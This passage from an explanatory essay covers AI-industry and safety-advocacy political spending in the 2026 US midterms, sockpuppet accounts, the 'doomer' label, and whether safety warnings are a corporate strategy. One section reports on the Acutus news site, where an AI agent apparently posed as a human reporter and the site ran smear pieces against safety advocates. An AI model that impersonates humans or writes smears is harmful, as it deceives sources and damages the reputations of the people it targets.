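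Critics believe the group's real aim was to scare other politicians. Sacha Haworth of The Tech Oversight Project said it wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers out of supporting AI safety rules, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. That strategy would make economic sense. If 100 legislators were considering AI bills and one colleague's defeat persuaded ten of them to give up, $8 million would have stopped ten bills at $800,000 each. Nobody has counted how many legislators backed down, if any did. The group says publicly that it opposes conflicting state laws, a position that many people without money in AI share.

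OpenAI wrote in a June 1 post that it neither directed Leading the Future nor could see into its operations. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that some OpenAI employees had demanded such a statement at a tense meeting with Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs. Lehane had advised on setting up the super PAC. According to Transformer, people in AI policy also believe he picked Vlasto to help lead it, and neither OpenAI nor the group denied this when asked.

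Nathan Leamer of Build American AI called OpenAI a funder in a text message that Transformer dates to May 3. He later added that the "corporate funders all have a say". Hunt replied that none of the group's organisations had ever received money from OpenAI and that Moffatt and Vlasto made all the decisions. The evidence establishes that OpenAI's president, Brockman, donated and that Lehane gave early advice, but not that the company itself gave money. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman.

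### Public First and the midterms

Public First supports candidates who want stricter oversight of AI. Anthropic pledged $20 million to it in February 2026, and Scripps News later reported that the group's political arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Competitors in the AI race were therefore also fighting each other, since Anthropic funded Public First and the president of another leading developer helped fund the opposing side.

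The results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which counted them shortly after the November election.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light national rules that override state laws | Stricter oversight |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
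| Winners | 41, with two races still uncalled | 10 |

Leading the Future won about 85 percent of its races and Public First 59 percent, but these rates are a poor measure of their influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) examined both networks' spending just before the election. According to HR NEWS' summary, they had put $50.7 million into the primaries and only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

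Leading the Future did badly in the harder races. It spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in heavily Republican South Carolina. It also backed House candidates who lost in North Carolina and Montana. Public First helped elect Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law.

Winning candidates did not always agree with the donors who had paid for their advertising. Leading the Future spent over $2 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, and he then publicly supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and warned that AI "could also destroy our kids". But a politician may still take a donor's calls after criticising the donor's industry, and a few such conversations can be very useful to a group that mostly wants to delay or weaken bills.

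The attack on Bores also hurt its backers. NDTV Profit reports that it mobilised safety advocates and angered OpenAI's employees, and that Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October and said he would not give again.

Both networks were small by the standards of American elections. Musk spent more than $445 million on the midterms, and Fairshake spent $166 million. Announced budgets can also overstate actual spending. A pro-Trump group called Innovation Council Action promised in March to spend $100 million promoting the president's AI policies. Almost three months later, Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no record of any spending. The group said earlier reports about its budget were still accurate.

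### The reporters at Acutus

In April 2026 Calvin received an email from "Michael Chen", who said he was a reporter for The Wire by Acutus and wanted a comment about an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen offered only written questions. Calvin passed the email to Johnston, whose organisation publishes Model Republic. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston (2026) concluded that Chen was almost certainly an AI agent and that the site had no reporters.

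Acutus had started on December 29, 2025, and had published 94 articles without naming an editor or author. A detection program classified 69 percent as entirely AI-written and another 28 percent as partly AI-written. Detectors can be wrong, but Johnston had stronger evidence from the site's publicly visible code, which included a button for generating a story draft and a box for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. Editorial review of a typical article took 44 seconds. Acutus published 42 articles that its own software had marked as needing revision.

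About 15 percent of the articles were about AI, and they mostly attacked state regulation, Anthropic and safety advocates. One was about John Sherman, a campaigner who had said on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the danger. Acutus wrote to the clients of Sherman's video business, which was unrelated to the podcast, to ask whether they would keep working with him. Other articles promoted drug companies, cryptocurrency and Republican Senate candidates, which suggests that the AI articles were for one of several clients.

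Who stood behind the site is less certain. Johnston's argument has several steps:

- Only four posts on X had linked to Acutus, and Patrick Hynes, the president of a public relations firm called Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them.
- The articles often favoured organisations on Novus' client list, and one quoted Hynes as an expert.
- Targeted Victory, Moffatt's firm, is also on that list.
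- Moffatt co-founded Leading the Future, and Brockman helps to fund it.

The link to Novus is fairly strong. Each later link is weaker, because a firm can do work for Targeted Victory that has nothing to do with Leading the Future, and Leading the Future can act without OpenAI's knowledge. Johnston marks the last part as an inference with the words "If I'm right". He also had reasons to suspect OpenAI. It had subpoenaed his organisation, and he believes the same political network attacked him through an anonymous account on X.

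Other accounts rely on his investigation but differ in how much they claim. Landymore's *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists* calls the links to OpenAI circumstantial and reports that the company had not replied before publication. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes a trail that "appears to lead back to OpenAI". PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI, had received its own email from Chen in February, but that email was evidence of the site's methods, not of who owned it. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) ties the site most directly to Novus, but also traces its connections to Leading the Future. It calls the site "backed by massive companies, Super PACs and PR firms", which is more than Johnston's evidence shows, though it allows that Leading the Future and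 OpenAI may be telling the truth in distancing themselves from the site.

Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* quotes Leading the Future as saying that a "third-party vendor" had apparently used Acutus without its knowledge and that it had ended the relationship. This reply confirms a business link between the super PAC and someone who used the site. Obsolete goes further and describes Build American AI as paying a contractor that used AI journalists to smear critics. The payment can reasonably be inferred from the reply, but neither the reply nor Johnston's evidence shows that anyone at the super PAC ordered the articles or that OpenAI paid for them.

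Hardly anyone read Acutus, and as of August it had published nothing since the investigation. It probably did more harm to the people it wrote about, and to experts who gave interviews to a program they mistook for a person, than to public opinion. But it may have been cheap to run. A human reporter would have needed about nine months of full-time work to write 94 articles at two days each.

### The "doomer" label

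"Doomer" strictly means someone who thinks AI will probably destroy humanity, but opponents of AI rules often use it for anyone who takes the possibility seriously. Sacks said in August 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", arguing that no company had used self-improving AI to pull far ahead of the others. This was a substantive argument from evidence, but it addressed one forecast rather than every kind of danger.

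In January 2026 Jensen Huang of Nvidia said on a podcast that respected people had done "a lot of damage" by spreading a "doomer narrative". He thought that constant talk of the end of the world scared people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. Nvidia sells AI chips, so it would lose a lot from a slowdown. Huang's claim could still be true, but he offered no evidence that safety research had lost funding because of the warnings.

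The word "doomer" does not distinguish between expecting a disaster and wanting to guard against one. A person can want strict rules for AI while thinking disaster is unlikely, just as someone who thinks a plane has a 2 percent chance of crashing would refuse to board it. Bores and Wiener asked companies for safety plans and incident reports, which is far less than the halt PauseAI demands. Calling all of them doomers lets a critic answer the most extreme position and ignore the others.

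In June 2026 Lorenz and Johnston, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, linked Leading the Future's network to two X accounts that seemed to oppose each other. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worried about AI, while "Jonathan Doomer" claimed to have quit his job to warn about it. Part of the evidence is timing. The first account appeared ten days after Build American AI filed its founding papers, and both accounts began posting about AI on the same day in October 2025.

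Obsolete reports that the second account, which parodied people worried about AI, also posted a picture of an assault rifle in response to a warning about AI, two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman's property. People associated with the super PAC then blamed such language for the violence. If the account was linked to the super PAC, someone working for the industry's side was producing the extremism that side condemned. But the timing alone could be a coincidence, and a contractor might have run the accounts without telling the super PAC's leaders, as Leading the Future says happened with Acutus.

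### Laws, funding and public opinion

SB 53 kept only part of SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It omits SB 1047's yearly audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The opposition to SB 1047 probably contributed to these omissions, but so did a group of experts Newsom appointed after the veto, who recommended starting with transparency.

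New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, still signed Bores's RAISE Act in December 2025, a month after Leading the Future had made him its target. Before signing, she secured changes that brought it closer to California's law.

In Congress, the main dispute is still whether a national law should override state rules, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. After the election, Hunt said, as a warning to safety advocates, that no AI regulation can pass the Senate without 60 votes. State laws remain in force until Congress or a court overrides them, so his group, Leading the Future, also needs 60 votes to override them through Congress.

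The campaigns seem to have increased the money available to their opponents. Public First aimed to raise $50 million and spent more than $63 million, while Leading the Future lost Brockman's second donation. This money was for elections, however. There is no evidence in these cases that a safety laboratory lost a grant or a company cut its safety budget because of a campaign, and the costs nonprofits describe are mostly for lawyers and staff time.

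Americans were uneasy about AI before most of this happened. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, and was 50 percent in 2025. In an October 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64 percent said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or nobody should ever develop it. In the NBC exit poll for the November 2026 election, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

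The questions in these polls differed, so the results do not show how much opinion changed in 2026. They do show that the industry's spending did not make most Americans comfortable with AI. Leading the Future's advertisements often did not mention AI, so they were unlikely to change anyone's mind about it. Voters had also seen a year of cyberattacks by people using AI and of arguments over data centres and electricity bills.

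It is less clear how much AI affected their votes. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported an exit poll in which 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision, but the question did not separate fear of the technology from anger about data centre construction. Just before the election, HR NEWS noted that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues deciding their vote. Even so, Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear those voters more than the industry's money.

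## The charge that safety warnings are themselves a strategy

People who attack safety work often say that the real strategic campaign is the warnings themselves. Some critics of big technology companies agree, and their case is serious. The people who warn about superintelligence include the heads of the companies trying to build it. Their warnings make them look indispensable to governments and make their products sound more powerful than anything on sale. They say the technology might kill everyone while asking investors for billions to build it before their rivals do, which gives people reason to question their motives.

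Critics say that warnings advertise a product's power, draw attention away from present harms, help companies that are behind to call for a pause, and lead to rules that burden small rivals. Some of these claims are hard to reconcile. David Sacks thinks Anthropic wants strict rules that only it can easily meet. James O'Sullivan, in his Noema magazine essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, thinks the warnings serve companies that want "minimal regulation". Different companies could have these two aims, but one company can hardly pursue both at once.

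### Rules that small rivals cannot afford

Safety rules often cost about the same whatever a company's size. If a safety plan, an audit and the legal work for them cost $5 million a year, a startup with $50 million in revenue would spend a tenth of it on compliance. Anthropic, whose revenue was reportedly running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, would spend less than 0.01 percent. Anthropic could therefore profit from such a rule because it burdens smaller competitors more, even if the rule made nobody safer.

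Sacks first accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025 and repeated the charge in August 2026, as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* The investor Gavin Baker had said on a podcast Sacks co-hosts that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". The exchange proves little, because Baker's story is second-hand and Anthropic has a strong interest in denying it. Sacks added that an AI regulator would work like the DMV, the American agency that issues driving licences, and that models would wait in line for approval while China faced no such limits.

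Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. The record mostly supports him on startups. 404 Media's *Anthropic promises Trump admin its AI is not woke* describes an earlier reply in which he pointed out that Anthropic had not supported California's SB 53 until the bill exempted all but the biggest labs. The charge is stronger for a company just above the law's revenue threshold of $500 million, which would pay 1 percent of its revenue in the example above.

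Kahn compares AI rules with food safety rules, which large restaurant chains probably find easier to follow than small restaurants do. San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and few diners would want to abolish inspections. The comparison is less reassuring for frontier AI, where only a handful of companies compete.

Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, though they should have welcomed it if safety warnings were an industry-wide plan to get rules that kept newcomers out. Anthropic did endorse SB 53, which binds Anthropic itself, but the law required little change because the company already published a safety framework. It had also asked for SB 1047 to be weakened. Anthropic seems to want some regulation on terms it can accept, so its support isn't purely selfless, but it doesn't prove a plot either.

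### Danger as advertising

O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence justifies enormous valuations for companies that have not shown a steady path to profit. If a company is building humanity's last invention, ordinary business measures seem irrelevant. He uses this to explain Microsoft's heavy investment in OpenAI.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds no evidence that warnings caused the investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT had come out in late 2022, and its success could explain both the funding and the worry about AI. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he is not neutral in this argument either.

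Many of the executives who gained most from the AI boom have played down the danger. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that the fear of an AI overlord was overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven in 2023. If fear helped sell AI, these executives would have had reason to encourage it.

Sam Altman's record is harder to interpret. In 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In a 2024 essay on the future of AI, when OpenAI needed far more money, he did not mention extinction. This does not fit the theory that warnings of extinction attract investors. It would fit a founder who used such warnings early on to attract idealistic staff and donors and dropped them when regulation came closer, but it would also fit one who changed his mind.

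Baker also blames Amodei's warnings for turning the public against AI and making business harder for the industry, which makes the advertising theory less convincing. A warning could attract investors while repelling voters, but a company that only wanted to advertise could praise its product without frightening anyone. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judges from long experience of corporate spin that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark are not faking. That is one reporter's impression, and sincere warnings can still help the company's business.

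### Present harms and distant ones

AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, published the third charge in April 2026. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with cigarette makers, who asked for more research. He argues that AI executives answer evidence of harm by pointing to a much bigger harm in the future, and that even the nuclear industry never tried this.

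His main evidence is the timing. In early 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. They were worried about discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. Official lists of AI risks from 2016 and 2021 had not mentioned societal collapse. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of an open letter about extinction signed by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. In the same speech she praised voluntary rules designed by American companies, and she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

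The sequence is suggestive, but it does not show that the warnings weakened the law. The AI Act still covers present harms, and O'Sullivan notes that it also has a section on the risks of the most general models. That section gave the leading developers more duties, which is evidence against a successful campaign to avoid them. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that executives met in secret to plan this, and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked.

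*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested part of the charge with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. In the first experiment, the threat headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The threat headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people still thought more likely than extinction.

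One result in the second experiment pointed the other way. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

The experiments measured opinions after a few minutes of reading, whereas Kayser-Bril's charge is about what governments do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. O'Sullivan points out that President Biden's 2023 order on AI placed its strongest requirements on the makers of the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues reply that the order also covered bias and fraud, and that Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes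 while vetoing SB 1047.

They accept that there may be some trade-off, which seems right, since staff a regulator assigns to one problem have less time for the other. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness in AI, sees a different problem. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, she says that money flowing to both camps has polarised policymakers at a time when civil rights need more of their attention.

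### Calling for a pause from behind

Elon Musk incorporated a company called X.AI in Nevada on March 9, 2023, according to Verdict. On March 22 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing powerful AI. The letter appeared on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which Musk had helped fund, as ABS-CBN's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* notes. By the time he launched the company publicly in July, he had bought thousands of Nvidia processors for it, Fortune (2023) reported.

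The signatories wanted to pause only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. A new company with no model could have kept working without breaking the terms. If it was 18 months behind OpenAI, a six-month pause would have cut the gap to 12 months. Reid Hoffman told Fortune that he looked "a little bit askance" at someone who called for a pause while speeding up his own effort. Hoffman also had a competing interest, since he had co-founded a rival AI company.

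This is the best-documented of the four cases, but it too has an innocent explanation. Musk had been warning about AI since at least 2014, when he called it potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He may have believed the warning, expected nobody to pause, and decided to build his own AI anyway. Kayser-Bril notes that none of the executives who signed kept to the pause.

Critics can also find a motive when the leader calls for a slowdown. Anthropic was ahead when Amodei called for one in September 2026, and a slowdown could have preserved its lead. But if critics attribute every call for a pause to a wish to catch up or stay ahead, no call could ever count as sincere. Asking what the caller would have to give up is more useful.

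### What a motive can show

The fear of superintelligence is older than OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". O'Sullivan accepts this history but argues that money spread the idea. Wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on groups that study or publicise the risk, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Two of the most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic.

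Some people who warn about AI have no product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Some people on the other side are also disinterested, including many academics who see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger. The existence of people like Hinton refutes the claim that the warnings are nothing but strategy, but it does not show that the warnings are right.

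If a company profits from alarm, its warning is weaker evidence of danger, but it is not evidence of safety. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a kind of AI is dangerous. The company would issue a warning 90 percent of the time if the danger is real and 60 percent of the time if it is not. By Bayes' rule, its warning should raise the voter's estimate only to about 14 percent. An independent scientist would warn 60 percent of the time if the danger is real and 10 percent of the time if it is not, so the scientist's warning should raise the estimate to 40 percent. A voter who ignores the company's warning should keep the original estimate of 10 percent rather than conclude that there is no danger.

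### Tests for doubt and alarm alike

Outsiders can rarely see a speaker's motives, but they can look for five signs of sincerity.

One test of sincerity is whether private and public statements agree. This test exposed the tobacco companies, whose own chemist had found the evidence against smoking persuasive. But applying it requires leaks or lawsuits, and people who have deceived themselves will pass it.

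One sign that a warning is sincere is that the speaker gives something up. Hinton gave up a job, and a developer that delays a profitable model gives up revenue. But some spending is really an investment. Anthropic's $20 million for candidates who favour AI rules, for example, could also buy it influence.

**Does the speaker disclose funding?** When Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" in 2025, he disclosed that his investment firm had put money into it (Fortune, 2025). Safety campaigners need to meet the same disclosure standard as the industry's influencers. ControlAI, a British group, sponsored an episode of a popular science channel that drew 1.8 million views, and the Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on AI safety content.

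One way to judge a claim about AI risk is to check whether the person making it says what evidence would refute it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) dismisses talk of extinction as "speculative ideology", but it also names the evidence it considers missing: AI that repeatedly improves itself, and AI that strategically pursues aims of its own. Readers can watch for both, and the first is closer than it was, now that AI speeds up Anthropic's research. A warning about something that has never happened is harder to test, but the person who issues it can still say what result would be reassuring.

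**Does the speaker accept corrections?** In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then Alphabet's chairman, suggested that people would notice a dangerous AI and switch it off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because people might misuse it. A change of mind, whether toward more concern or less, is a good sign if it follows the evidence and not the speaker's interests.

The table applies the tests to Musk's signature and to Sacks's claim in August 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong".

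| Test | Musk signs the pause letter | Sacks says the "Doomer narratives" were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private and public positions agree | Doubtful: he had incorporated an AI company 13 days earlier | No known contradiction |
| Speaker pays a cost | No: his company had no model to pause | No: the claim supported the light rules he wanted |
| Interests disclosed | Partly: he signed as the head of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter | Mostly: his government post and his career as an investor were well known |
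| Names evidence that would refute it | No: the letter puts its main warnings as questions | Yes: a company using self-improving AI to pull far ahead |
| Accepts corrections | No clear case | Doubtful: he repeated the capture charge after Amodei had pointed out the exemptions |

Musk does badly on these tests, but the letter's argument does not depend on him. Yoshua Bengio, a leading academic AI researcher, also signed it and would do much better. Sacks does better than Musk because he made a claim that people can check, and no company has yet left the others far behind. However, his claim covers only one forecast and has little bearing on dangers that could arise without a runaway leader. The tests help a reader decide how far to trust a speaker, which matters most when the reader cannot judge the argument directly.

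### Correcting false claims

Seth Baum followed his paper on politicised scepticism with *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (Baum, 2018). His clearest example of a falsehood is Steven Pinker's statement that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build AGI. A survey had found 45 such projects, including one at Pinker's university. Most disputed claims about superintelligence are harder to judge. For instance, nobody yet knows whether a dangerous system would fool its testers or give itself away first, so it is too early to call either side misinformed.

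Baum would rather prevent false beliefs than correct them, because they persist after correction. In one set of experiments, people heard that volatile chemicals had caused a fire and then learned that there had been no chemicals. They accepted the correction but went on blaming the chemicals when they retold the story.

He proposes five ways to prevent false claims from spreading:

- Teach prominent speakers about the subject, as climate scientists have done with television weather forecasters.
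- Make false claims costly to a speaker's reputation.
- Use pressure from staff and customers to keep companies accurate.
- Steer journalists towards questions that are really open.
- Ban corporate deception by law.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the threat of reputational damage deters false statements. American state legislators made fewer of them after researchers sent them letters about the harm a fact-checker's bad verdict could do to them. But Baum warns that public criticism can alienate the people building AI and please professional contrarians. His own suggestion of spreading the message that Pinker is "unenlightened about AI" is uncomfortably close to calling someone a doomer. He expects little from the law, because the American case against the tobacco companies took ten years from filing to appeal, and AI changes much faster.

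Once a false belief has spread, Baum recommends building and publicising agreement among experts, acknowledging what people feel they have at stake, warning them about false claims in advance, and explaining in detail why a claim is wrong. Later research gives these methods mixed support. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* reports that corrections generally reduce false beliefs but often miss the people most vulnerable to them. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* presents less encouraging evidence. It cites one meta-analysis (a study that pools many others) that found no significant effect from correcting falsehoods about science, and another that found false beliefs persisted more strongly after more detailed corrections.

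That seems to contradict Baum's advice to explain things in detail, which rests on studies of science teaching. Both findings could be right, because students have time to follow an explanation and a reason to try. Baum makes a similar point, and recommends long explanations more for experts and classrooms than for television or social media.

Psychologists call the advance warnings inoculation. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a statement by the American Psychological Association, describes it as a warning that somebody may try to mislead people, followed by a short refutation of what they will hear. The evidence for inoculation is weaker than it once looked. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) note that it helps people recognise manipulation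 when researchers test them directly, but found that it did much less in a social media feed. Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*, report serious problems with a widely cited review that the association's statement also cites.

In the argument over AI, inoculation could also lead people to dismiss honest speakers. Either "companies exaggerate the danger to sell their products" or "companies deny the danger to avoid rules" could have this effect when used as an advance warning. Warning about one specific falsehood is safer, such as the claim that SB 1047 would have jailed developers for failing to foresee misuse, because anyone can check it against the text of the bill.
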